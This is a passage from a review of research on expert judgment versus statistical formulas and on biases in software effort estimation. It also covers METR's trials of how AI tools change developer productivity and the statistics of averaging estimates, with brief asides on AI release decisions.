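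An experiment by Goldberg (1970) shows how much inconsistency can reduce the accuracy of expert judgment. He gave 29 clinicians personality-test profiles of psychiatric patients, each with 11 scores, and asked them to judge whether each patient was neurotic or psychotic. He then built a formula for each clinician that imitated how that person had weighted the scores. On new cases, 26 of the 29 formulas did better than the clinicians they imitated. According to Kahneman and Klein, the only plausible explanation is that random variation made the clinicians' judgments substantially less accurate.

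The experts may still supply information that the formula needs. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal. The doctors recorded several features of each biopsy and rated the overall severity of the disease. These ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did predict survival. Dawes concludes that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find.

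### Equal weights

Dawes found that a formula for combining evidence usually doesn't need carefully chosen weights. In one of his examples, the University of Oregon wanted to predict how its staff would later rate 111 graduate students in psychology. A formula used each student's admissions-test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their previous university. When the weights were fitted to half of the students and tested on the others, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with the later ratings. With equal weights, the correlation was 0.48. For the admissions committee's ratings it was 0.19, although Dawes could make that comparison for only 23 of the students.

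Dawes and Corrigan had found much the same in other data. The table shows the correlation between predictions and outcomes for several methods. For the random weights, the researchers randomized only the sizes and made sure that each piece of evidence counted in the right direction.

| What people predicted | Judges | Formulas imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
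|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Staff ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights did about as well as the formulas imitating the judges, or better. So the imitations in Goldberg's experiment beat the clinicians because they were consistent, and there is little sign that the clinicians' weights contained any special insight.

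Equal weighting requires putting the evidence on a common scale. Dawes gives the example of two applicants, one with a test score of 750 and average grades of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. The average applicant in the example has 650 and 3.5, and the standard deviations are 75 points and 0.25. The first applicant is therefore 1.33 standard deviations above average on the test and 0.80 below on grades, for a total of 0.53. The second is 0.40 above on the test and 0.80 above on grades, for a total of 1.20, and so ranks higher.

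Counting the test double would reverse the order of this pair, giving the first applicant 1.87 and the second 1.60. But such reversals are uncommon. When test scores and grades are unrelated, the totals from equal weights have a correlation of 0.95 with the totals from counting the test double. If test scores and grades also follow a bell curve, the two formulas put about nine out of ten pairs of applicants in the same order. The formulas agree even more often when good test scores and good grades tend to go together, as they usually do.

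Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample. According to Dawes, a formula may need 15 to 20 past cases for each piece of evidence before fitted weights beat equal ones on new cases. The table is consistent with this, since fitted weights did best in predicting neurosis or psychosis, where the researchers had 861 patients and 11 test scores, but not in predicting grades, where they had 90 students and ten pieces of evidence. By the same rule, a software company that wanted to estimate effort from five factors would need 75 to 100 finished projects.

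Equal weights can also help when there are no outcomes to fit a formula to. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which opponents said caused worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what they wanted from a bullet, then asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those qualities. The policymakers could not agree on how important each quality was, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the qualities equally. They found a bullet that the experts rated better than the current one at both stopping an attacker and avoiding injuries, and the city council accepted it. The case shows that a simple formula can settle a dispute about values and technical facts, but the choice still depended on the accuracy of the experts' ratings.

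### Broken legs

Meehl's broken-leg example is the classic argument for letting an expert overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula, because the injury is decisive but too rare for the formula to include. Jørgensen applies the term "broken leg" to what software estimators know about particular programmers.

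Experts see too many exceptions to a formula's predictions. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported that when clinicians were free to depart from a statistical conclusion, they reversed more correct predictions than wrong ones. Suppose a formula gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no predictions right, and an expert reverses 20 of the 100. If the expert chooses no better than chance, about 16 of those 20 will have been right, and accuracy falls to about 68%. To keep accuracy at 80%, the expert has to find ten of the formula's 20 errors with only 20 reversals. A more accurate formula makes fewer errors, so they are harder to find.

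Exceptions to a formula may seem more common than they are because, as Dawes notes, people easily recall individual cases, such as someone with an unremarkable test score who went on to earn a doctorate. A hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for distinguishing neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, although Dawes knew of no clinician who had done better than it. The hospital could have checked whether its staff made fewer errors overall by recording every prediction made by the staff and by the formula.

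Many prison and probation services face this problem routinely, because they let staff depart from the result of a risk assessment tool. *Betting Against the Odds* calls this power, known as the clinical override, important but largely understudied. A sensible safeguard would be to require staff to name the fact that justifies an override, because another person can check a fact such as a broken leg but not a general feeling that the case is different.

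### Business forecasting

Judgment has a better record in business forecasting, where conditions change and people often know things that are missing from the sales figures. Jørgensen cites a study by Sanders and Ritzman (1991), which found that judgment was more accurate than models in unstable conditions but less accurate in stable ones. Webby and O'Connor (1996) and Goodwin (2000) found that judgment did better than statistical models when a lot of contextual information was available.

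A formula that forecasts next month's sales from the last three years will be wrong if the shop's main competitor closes tomorrow. The manager may not know exactly how much sales will rise, but knows that they will. This is a broken-leg case, except that such events are common in business. Lawrence and O'Connor (1996) suggested that many of the studies that favoured models had instead used settings where the important variables were well known in advance and the experts had little information that the model lacked.

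Other business studies favour the models. Whitecotton, Sanders and colleagues (1998) found that models did better when the extra information included irrelevant material, presumably because it influenced people's judgments. More context therefore helps only if the expert can tell which parts matter.

In a study by Libby (1976), which Dawes describes, 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. Half of the firms did. The officers saw five financial ratios that they had asked for, and classified 74% of the firms correctly on average. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone would have classified 80% correctly, and only nine of the officers did better. If Dawes picked this ratio after seeing how all five had performed, the 80% somewhat overstates its accuracy, but formulas that other researchers tested on new cases reached about 78%. The loan officers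 could not visit the firms or talk to their managers, so the study fits Lawrence and O'Connor's explanation. The research on hiring fits it less well, because experts who knew the organisation still did worse than a formula.

### The conditions for reliable intuition

Kahneman and Klein started from opposing views of expert intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well, but the training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless. Klein had studied experts such as fire commanders, who often made good decisions under pressure without comparing options. They recognised the kind of fire, thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out and changed it if they saw a problem.

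Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. Both accepted Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation reminds the expert of information in memory that provides the answer. For this to work, the environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had adequate opportunity to learn them through practice and good feedback.

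Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Researchers found that experienced nurses could spot babies with dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how. Detailed interviews uncovered the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A regular environment can still involve chance, as in poker, where a skilled player loses many hands but can learn which bets are good.

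Long-term political forecasting does not meet the conditions. In a long study by Philip Tetlock, highly educated experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein argue that large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast far ahead. Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed excellent at predicting which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and so infected them himself.

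Experts can't tell from their own confidence whether they have this kind of skill. A person feels confident when the evidence forms a consistent story, even if the evidence is poor. Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend judging an intuition by the regularity of the environment and the expert's history of learning in it.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had reached a similar view by comparing occupations. He argued that researchers disagreed about experts largely because they had studied different ones. Those who studied physicists or chess players found skill, and those who studied clinical psychologists found error. His list of the features that favour good and poor judgment is more detailed than Kahneman and Klein's two conditions:

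| Favours good judgment | Favours poor judgment |
|---|---|
| The thing judged stays the same | It changes |
| Decisions about things | Decisions about behaviour |
| Experts agree on what they are looking at | Experts disagree |
| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| Repetitive tasks | Unique tasks |
| Feedback available | Feedback unavailable |
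| Objective analysis available | Only subjective analysis |
| The problem can be broken into parts | It cannot |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

Livestock judges, astronomers and test pilots performed well in the research Shanteau reviewed, while stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors did well at some parts of their work and poorly at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. For example, an auditor may be reliable about unpaid invoices but poor at noticing signs of fraud.

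### How well this explains the software results

Effort estimation has features from both sides of Shanteau's list. Jørgensen notes that estimators can break a project into parts and that people expect some errors, which should help them. But each project is unique, and its cost depends on how people behave. Feedback is slow, since a project may take a year to finish, and it can mislead, since teams may work to meet their estimates. This mix suggests that estimators will be mediocre and improve little with time, which is roughly what the evidence shows. Jørgensen found no sign that estimates had become substantially more accurate over the years.

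In the experiment by Vicinanza and colleagues, the most accurate manager had the most relevant experience and tried to recall a similar project, much as Simon's definition would suggest. That manager also seems to have had a skill that was hard to reduce to rules. Goldberg's formulas usually beat the clinicians they were modeled on, but Estor, the program modeled on this manager, did worse than the manager, though the comparison covered only five projects.

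The conditions are less helpful for predicting whether an expert will beat a model, because a regular environment improves both experts and formulas. Experts can also outperform a bad formula without being good themselves. This probably explains part of their record in software, where both experts and formulas had large errors on average.

Dawes wrote in 1979 that a literature search had found no study in which clinical judgment beat statistical prediction when both used the same codable information. Software experts did so in three of four studies, but at least two of those three results came from experiments by Vicinanza and colleagues, whose models were uncalibrated. The weights in Dawes's formulas were fitted to data from the same group of students or patients whose outcomes they predicted. Jørgensen also suggests that the relationships behind medical predictions are more stable than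 those in software because they rest on biology.

Software models also have a harder task than most of the formulas in Dawes's table, which only had to rank people. Some critics objected that correlation ignores how serious particular mistakes are. Dawes replied that most social decisions involve choosing the best options from a set, such as the strongest applicants, and that a good ranking is enough for this. But a client paying for software needs to know how many hours it will take, just as an AI developer needs to know whether a model is safe enough to release, not only whether it is safer than another. Equal weights could rank a company's projects by size but not estimate the hours for any of them, and uncalibrated COCOMO had much the same weakness.

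The studies by Webby and O'Connor and by Goodwin suggest that software experts should do best when they have contextual information that the model lacks. But across the sixteen software studies, experts with such information outperformed the models no more often than experts without it. The extra information may have included too much irrelevant material, as in the study by Whitecotton and colleagues. Or sixteen studies with very different models and projects may be too few to reveal the effect.

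Fractionated expertise may explain why models seemed to help with very large software projects, if that weak finding is real. An estimator who handles dozens of small tasks a year has many chances to learn from mistakes, but may see only two or three huge projects in a career. The estimator may feel equally confident about both, so a company would have to keep separate records for each to know whom to trust.

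## Experiments on the biases of expert estimators

The experiments below test for causes of experts' errors. Most involve software, and many come from Jørgensen and colleagues at Simula Research Laboratory in Norway.

### Overoptimism

Software projects overrun by 30–40% on average, and that figure has barely changed since the 1980s, according to AcaWiki's *What we do and don't know about software development effort estimation*, a summary of a 2014 article by Jørgensen.

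In an experiment reported in *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism* (Jørgensen, 2010), 50 developers at a Polish company estimated how many hours it would take to build a database application. Four other companies had already built it independently, in a median of about 700 hours. The developers were in two groups with different instructions, and the groups' median estimates were 316 and 200 hours, both less than half of that median. They worked quickly from a shortened specification, so a company preparing a real bid might have done better. But three of the four companies that built the application had also overrun their own estimates by much more than 25%.

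People are generally too optimistic about their own future performance, a tendency that psychologists call the planning fallacy. Jørgensen's 2004 review lists several possible reasons. People tend to think they are better than average, and they have trouble separating the best case from the realistic one. Optimism also seems to grow with control over a task, so a developer who will do it alone may be more optimistic than a manager who will supervise it.

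Buehler and colleagues (1994), whom Jørgensen cites, found that people were more realistic about other people's work than about their own. They predicted their own work by thinking about how they would do it, and other people's by thinking about how long similar tasks had taken. This suggests having someone who will not do the work make the estimate, which was the only effective remedy tested in another study in the review. However, Jørgensen could find no published test of this in software. An outsider may also lack the contextual information that gives an expert an advantage over a formula, and developers may try harder to meet an estimate they made themselves.

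Some of the average overrun would remain even if nobody were optimistic, because clients often choose the cheapest offer. Suppose five companies bid on a project that will take 1,000 hours, and their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 250 hours. If the errors follow a bell curve, the lowest estimate will average about 710 hours, and a project with that estimate overruns by 41%. According to AcaWiki's summary, clients' focus on low prices is a major reason for overruns. But the Polish developers estimated less than half of what the work had taken, even though they were not competing for a contract.

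### Ranges that are too narrow

When software professionals give a range that they are 90% sure will contain the actual effort a project takes, the range contains it only 60–70% of the time, according to Jørgensen's 2010 paper.

Jørgensen's 2014 article points out that some standard planning methods depend on these ranges. One of them, PERT, usually computes the expected effort as follows:

Expected effort = (Minimum + 4 × Most likely + Maximum) / 6

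If an estimator gives a minimum of 80 hours, a most likely value of 100 and a maximum of 150, the PERT formula gives an estimate of 105 hours. If a realistic maximum would have been 300 hours, the estimate should have been 130. Although the formula is mechanical, an overconfident expert who sets the maximum too low still makes the plan's estimate too low.

The article recommends setting the range from records of past errors. Jørgensen and Sjøberg developed a method for this in *An Effort Prediction Interval Approach Based on the Empirical Distribution*. In a simple version, a company with records of 19 similar projects divides each project's actual effort by its estimate. Suppose the lowest ratio is 0.9 and the highest is 1.8. If the next project is of the same kind, its ratio has a 90% chance of falling between them, so an estimate of 500 hours gets a range of 450 to 900.

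People don't always adjust their estimates as much as their past errors suggest they should. In *Eliminating Over-Confidence in Software Development Effort Estimates*, Jørgensen and Moløkken (2004) asked nineteen teams to estimate the minimum and maximum effort for the same project, and told some of them to use their past estimation errors. Those errors influenced the minimum more than the maximum, although the usual mistake is to set the maximum too low. A company can avoid this by calculating the range from its records of past errors.

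The calculation has a weakness too, because it gives every project with the same estimate the same range, even if the developers know that one is riskier. There is some evidence that software professionals use such knowledge better than formal models do. But in a study of 54 software maintainers, a model based only on whether a task was small or large was better than the maintainers at predicting which tasks would run into major problems.

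### Anchors and irrelevant information

An anchor is a figure that pulls later estimates towards it. In a study Jørgensen reports in his 2004 review, software professionals made one estimate from very little information and a second when they knew more. The researchers told them not to use the first figure, but it still strongly influenced the second.

A client's budget can also anchor an estimate. Jørgensen's 2014 article suggests that anchoring may be strongest when estimators know of such a constraint, even if nobody means to influence them. This differs from the pressure in his debate with Boehm, where a client talks an expert into a lower estimate, because an anchored expert may sincerely believe the estimate.

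The wording of the question can also act as an anchor. A manager can ask how many hours a job will take, or how much of it the team can finish in a given number of hours. The answers to both questions should imply the same productivity, but in experiments with software professionals the second question led to much lower effort estimates. The second question is common in companies that plan work in short, fixed periods.

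Information can mislead estimators even when it contains no numbers. Scrum Inc.'s *Extraneous information and anchoring effects* describes research by Stein Grimstad at Simula and notes that irrelevant details in a specification lead to higher estimates. In another experiment by Jørgensen, developers first answered unrelated questions about either similarity, such as which city was most like another, or averages, such as a typical height. Those who had answered the similarity questions were much more likely to base their software estimates on the most similar past project.

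Laboratory experiments may exaggerate how much irrelevant or misleading information biases estimates at work. As Aranda (2011) recounts in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*, Jørgensen and Grimstad paid 46 outsourcing companies to estimate the same five projects. Some companies received the original specifications, and others received altered versions, including one that was shortened without losing any content and one that mentioned that the client expected an unrealistically low cost. The effects were much smaller than in the laboratory. The companies may have had more time or better procedures than laboratory participants, but the study doesn't show which made the difference.

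Companies can prevent anchoring more easily than they can correct it, since there is no reliable way to undo it once people have seen the figure. Someone other than the estimator can remove budgets and sales language from the specification and ask a neutral question. An AI developer could similarly keep the planned launch date from the people who assess a model's risks. The field experiment suggests that the benefit may be modest, but the precaution takes little effort.

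### Estimating the same task twice

Goldberg's clinicians did worse than formulas that copied their judgments because those judgments varied at random. Software estimators are inconsistent too. In one experiment, seven experienced professionals estimated sixty tasks over three months. Six of the tasks appeared twice. Each person's two estimates of the same task differed by 71% on average, and the correlation between them was 0.7.

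The experiment had only 42 such pairs, so these figures are rough. But the descriptions were the same, so no change in the task can explain the differences. The correlation also limits how accurate the estimates could be. If the variation is random, a single estimate can't have a correlation of more than about 0.84 (the square root of 0.7) with the actual effort, even if the person's judgment is otherwise perfect.

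Inconsistency also makes it harder to learn from experience. If a developer estimates ten hours for a task that takes fifteen, but might have said seventeen on another day, they learn little from the error about whether to raise their next estimate. Claude's estimates were more stable across rewordings of Anthropic's question, with correlations of about 0.9, though the tasks were different.

### Conflicting goals

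Estimators sometimes have goals besides accuracy. A company bidding for a contract wants a figure low enough to win and high enough to make a profit. A manager may want a demanding target so that people work efficiently. Neither figure has to match the effort the job will most likely take, but Jørgensen reports that software companies often fail to distinguish bids, targets and estimates of the most likely effort. If a company expects a job to take 1,000 hours but bids 800 to win it, and then uses 800 as its plan, the overrun comes from a commercial decision and better estimation would not have prevented it.

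There is little direct evidence from software on how much conflicting goals affect the accuracy of estimates. Jørgensen relies mainly on studies of judgment in other fields, which found that such goals made predictions less realistic. Based on interviews with 17 software managers, one group of researchers had also described estimation as partly a political tug-of-war.

Rewarding people for accuracy can make them less accurate. In several psychological studies, people did worse when they felt personally responsible for being accurate or stood to earn money for it. This seems to happen mainly when the judgment is difficult, perhaps because pressure makes people rely on instinct. Jørgensen also cites an experiment in which cockroaches took longer to get through a maze when other cockroaches were present.

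The software studies seem to contradict this. In a survey by Lederer and Prasad (1998), using the accuracy of estimates to evaluate staff had a larger effect on accuracy than any other factor. Jørgensen suggests two reasons. People may think more critically if they know someone will check their estimates, and they may adjust the work to fit the estimate, for instance by leaving out a feature. Only the first makes the prediction better. He advises evaluating accuracy without strong rewards or punishments. The second reason should matter less in release decisions, because staff can't make a model safer to match a forecast of its risk unless they add safeguards.

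### Listing more risks

Asking people to list more ways that something could go wrong can make their predictions less realistic. In an experiment by Sanna and Schwarz (2004), students who listed twelve ways they might fail an exam predicted better results than students who listed three, and were more overoptimistic about when they would finish studying.

Jørgensen tested whether this happens to professionals. In each of his four experiments, one group spent little effort listing risks and another spent more. In the first three, developers then estimated how long a small software project would take them and how likely it was to succeed. Success mainly meant staying within 25% of the estimate. In the fourth, project managers judged the chance that a conference would attract at least 200 people and satisfy nearly all of them. The table shows the figures for the group that spent less effort first,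 then those for the other group.

| Participants | Average number of risks | Median estimate, hours | Median chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 developers in Ukraine | 2.5 and 3.0 | 160 and 150 | 80% and 80% |
| 49 developers in Vietnam | 1.0 and 3.4 | 120 and 80 | 80% and 85% |
| 50 developers in Poland | 1.0 and 4.1 | 316 and 200 | 70% and 80% |
| 29 project managers in Norway | 2.9 and 7.9 | None | 55% and 70% |

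The groups that did more gave lower estimates in all three software experiments, and were at least as confident as the other groups in all four experiments. People should be less confident of meeting a lower estimate, however. In the software experiments, the groups that did more also rated their own competence more highly. In Ukraine, for example, 74% of the developers who did more called themselves good or very good at this kind of work, compared with 64% of the others. The two groups had rated their general competence about equally before the experiment.

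Each experiment provides only weak evidence on its own. In one-sided tests, the p-values were 0.3, 0.2 and 0.09 for the estimates and ranged from 0.05 to 0.3 for confidence. Combining them with Stouffer's method, a standard technique, gives p-values of about 0.06 for the estimates and 0.02 for confidence. The evidence that listing more risks made people more confident is therefore moderately good, and the evidence that it lowered their estimates is a little weaker.

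One of several explanations Jørgensen offers is the illusion of control, in which people who have spent time thinking about risks come to feel that they can manage them. The higher ratings of competence are consistent with this explanation.

Another explanation is that people usually think of the most serious risks first and minor ones last, so the minor ones are freshest in their minds when they make the estimate. In the Polish experiment, 15 of the 25 developers who listed more risks rated their first risk as highly severe, but only three rated the last one that way. People may also notice that it is getting hard to think of more risks and conclude that there can't be many.

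The idea that an ending can dominate a judgment comes partly from an experiment by Kahneman and colleagues (1993). People held a hand in cold water for 60 seconds. In a second trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water became slightly warmer. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it involved more pain in total, apparently because it ended less painfully.

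Jørgensen's experiments don't show which explanation is right. He also chose simple projects so that a longer list was unlikely to add anything important. The developers in Poland mostly named the same main risks whether they listed one or several. One of these, connecting the new system to an existing database, was a major reason for the overruns when the four companies built it, so naming the right risk was evidently not enough to make people allow for it.

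Looking for risks is still worthwhile, because a longer search could reveal a serious danger that nobody had thought of and make estimates more realistic. But a safety team that lists thirty ways an AI model could cause harm and then immediately gives an overall verdict may make a biased estimate. If the order of the list is the problem, the team could return to the most serious risk before making an estimate, or wait a day. It could also estimate the likelihood and harm of each risk separately and add up the results.

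### METR's 2025 trial

The experiments so far compared people's estimates with each other or with the time a task took. METR's trial tested the harder judgment of how much a tool changed the time people needed.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When allowed to use AI, most programmers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

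The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. The experts read a detailed description of the trial and could earn at least $50 for an accurate answer.

| | Change in working time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
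| Measured effect | 19% more |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected to take 76 minutes with AI. Afterwards they thought it had taken 80, but it had really taken 119. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% more time, but even if it were only 2%, both the forecasts and the later estimates were far too optimistic.

The programmers were wrong about whether AI saved time, but they were much better at predicting which tasks would take longer. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it.

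Kahneman and Klein's conditions help explain the difference. A programmer who uses AI on a task finds out how long it took, but not how long it would have taken without AI. Without that feedback, people may rely on how the work felt, and some of the programmers said that using AI took less effort. Screen recordings showed that the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up when they could use AI. They spent part of the time saved writing instructions, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

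The programmers reported their own working times, and they knew when they were using AI. But the researchers found similar results when they measured and analysed the times in other ways. They warned against assuming that AI would slow down people who knew less about the code or worked on smaller projects.

People can also underestimate how much AI helps. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares METR's trial with an earlier experiment in which programmers built a simple web server. AI cut their time by more than half, but they estimated the gain at only about 35%. Programmers in the two studies gave fairly similar estimates, even though AI slowed them down in METR's trial and sped them up in the earlier experiment. Two studies are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that people may report a moderate gain whatever the actual effect.

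### METR's later results

The slowdown is weak evidence of how useful AI is now. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with better AI tools and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial had problems because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI.

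METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced working time by 18% for the ten returning programmers, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new programmers, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, since the people and tasks likely to benefit most were missing. The drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put some programmers off.

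*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI saved the programmers in this trial 6% of their time overall and 12% on tasks where they had predicted a large benefit. The programmers may therefore have had some idea of where AI would help most, even if they were bad at judging how much.

By November 2026 METR had tried another design that avoids asking anyone to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour results of those with Opus 4.6 in about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compared two AI models, so the gain over working without AI may be much larger.

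METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave speeds between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier pace. Outsiders can't fully check the result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but the result agrees in direction with METR's other recent findings.

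Self-reports remain hard to interpret, even though AI now clearly helps. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about AI's effect on the speed of their work and on its value. The two can differ, since a researcher might use AI to build a data display in an hour instead of days when the display was never important to the project. The median answer was that AI made people three times as fast. METR asked about value in three different ways, and the median answers were that AI made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable.

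METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They knew about the 2025 trial and may have corrected, or overcorrected, for it. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so the sample may not be typical. METR recommends that AI companies define the gain carefully in such surveys and prioritize asking managers or productivity researchers over asking the people doing the work. This matters for release decisions because Anthropic has used a staff survey to help judge what a model can do.

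### Checklists, feedback and track records

Many estimators overrun their estimates year after year, so experience alone is not a reliable remedy. Reflecting on past errors does not seem to be one either. In one experiment, twenty software professionals estimated and completed the same five tasks. Half were a control group, and the other half had to spend at least 30 minutes after each task working out what they could learn from their errors. This did not make their later estimates more accurate or their views of their own uncertainty more realistic. Five tasks may be too few to learn from, and a person whose estimates are inconsistent may draw a lesson from a random error.

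AcaWiki's summary of Jørgensen's 2014 article is more positive about checklists and relevant records of past projects, which it lists as improving accuracy. It recommends that each organisation write its own checklist. What is on the checklist probably matters. The Vietnamese developers who listed more risks also had a short checklist of risk factors, and they gave lower estimates than the others. A checklist of work that people tend to forget, such as testing and documentation, should help more because each item adds hours to the total. Records don't always help either. Jørgensen reviewed a study of 14 student projects in which teams that used a database of earlier projects were no more accurate than teams that did not.

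Companies can also try to choose better estimators. Among the twenty professionals in the study mentioned earlier, the correlation between past and later accuracy was 0.40. Part of a good record is luck, so someone who had been one standard deviation better than average could expect to be only 0.4 standard deviations better the next time. Past accuracy is still useful to a company deciding between two people who seem equally qualified.

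If people's skill stays the same and their errors are otherwise random, a record four times as long would raise the correlation to about 0.54. Even an unlimited record would not raise it above 0.63, because chance would still affect the later tasks. A company that keeps every estimate can choose its experts better, but it probably will not find one who is nearly always right.

The track record also has to be for the same kind of question. A programmer in METR's first trial might have had a good reputation for predicting how long tasks would take, but that would have been a poor reason to trust their estimate of how much time AI saved. An AI developer choosing people to judge whether a model is dangerous has a similar problem if it only has records of how well they predicted benchmark scores.

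## Studies of combining experts with models

Past accuracy only roughly predicts who will estimate best next time. A company that cannot reliably pick the best estimator can combine several estimates instead.

### Why averaging reduces error

When two estimates are averaged, the error of the average is never larger than the mean of their errors, and it is smaller whenever one estimate is too high and the other too low. Suppose an expert estimates that a job will take 80 hours, a model's estimate is 130, and the job takes 100. The errors are 20 and 30 hours, but the average of the estimates is 105, which is off by only 5. If the model's estimate had been 70, both would have been too low, and their average of 75 would have been off by 25 hours, the mean of the two errors.

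How often that happens depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. If neither estimator is biased, the variance of the average's error is:

Variance = (σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂) / 4

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two errors, which describe their typical size, and ρ is the correlation between them. If both errors have the same standard deviation σ, the formula reduces to σ²(1 + ρ)/2. A correlation of 0.3 gives 0.65σ², and the square root of 0.65 is about 0.81, so averaging makes the typical error 19% smaller. With a correlation of 0.92, the reduction is only 2%. Averaging five estimators whose errors are all correlated at 0.3 would reduce the typical error by 34%, but no number of such estimators could reduce it by more than 45%.

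Averaging an expert's estimate with a model's does not remove a bias that both share. If both estimates tend to be 30% too low, their average will be as well.

Both correlations in the example are realistic. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (Ihsine and Ihsine, 2026) compared three formal models with one company's recorded estimates for 145 projects. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.92 with one another, but only 0.31 to 0.34 with the errors of the company's estimates. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of fifty years of research, explains that errors rarely cancel out when forecasts come from similar methods and overlapping information. Adding a second model may therefore help much less than adding an expert.

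Averaging two estimators can reduce accuracy if one is much worse than the other, even when their errors have a low correlation. At a correlation of 0.3, a plain average beats the better estimator only if the other's typical error is less than about 1.46 times as large. If it is twice as large, the average is 24% worse than the better estimator alone. The ideal weights would then be about 89% for the better estimator and 11% for the other, but they improve on the better estimator by only 2%, so a company would gain little from combining the two.

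### The four studies in software

Only four of the sixteen studies in Jørgensen's 2007 review tested a combination of experts and models. The table gives the errors he reports. The percentages in the first row are the errors of the average estimates, those in the next two rows are mean absolute percentage errors (MAPEs), and the hours are total errors over all the tasks.

| What people estimated | Experts | Best model | Combination |
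|---|---|---|---|
| One project, 14 project leaders | 255% | 246% | 246% |
| 48 projects, 68 professionals | 243% | 127% | 126% |
| 145 maintenance projects | 25% | 44% | 27% |
| 26 tasks, first test set | 296 hours | 241 hours | 214 hours |
| 26 tasks, second test set | 410 hours | 223 hours | 226 hours |

The first row is the 1990 experiment by Kusters and colleagues, in which project leaders used judgment to combine their own estimate with those from two models. The average estimates were all far too high for a project of eight person-months, so combining them could not cancel out the errors. The leaders' final estimates averaged 27.7 person-months, which was still closer than a plain average of all three figures. That would have been about 35, because the worse model's estimates averaged 48.5.

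In the second study, by Myrtveit and Stensrud (1999), each professional estimated a project unaided, then again after seeing a model's estimate. One model, which searched for similar past projects, had an error of 154%, and professionals who had seen its estimate did better, at 126%. The other model, a formula fitted to past projects, had an error of 127%, and professionals who had seen its estimate did slightly worse, at 136%. Combining their judgment with a model's estimate roughly halved the professionals' errors, but on average they believed it had brought no benefit.

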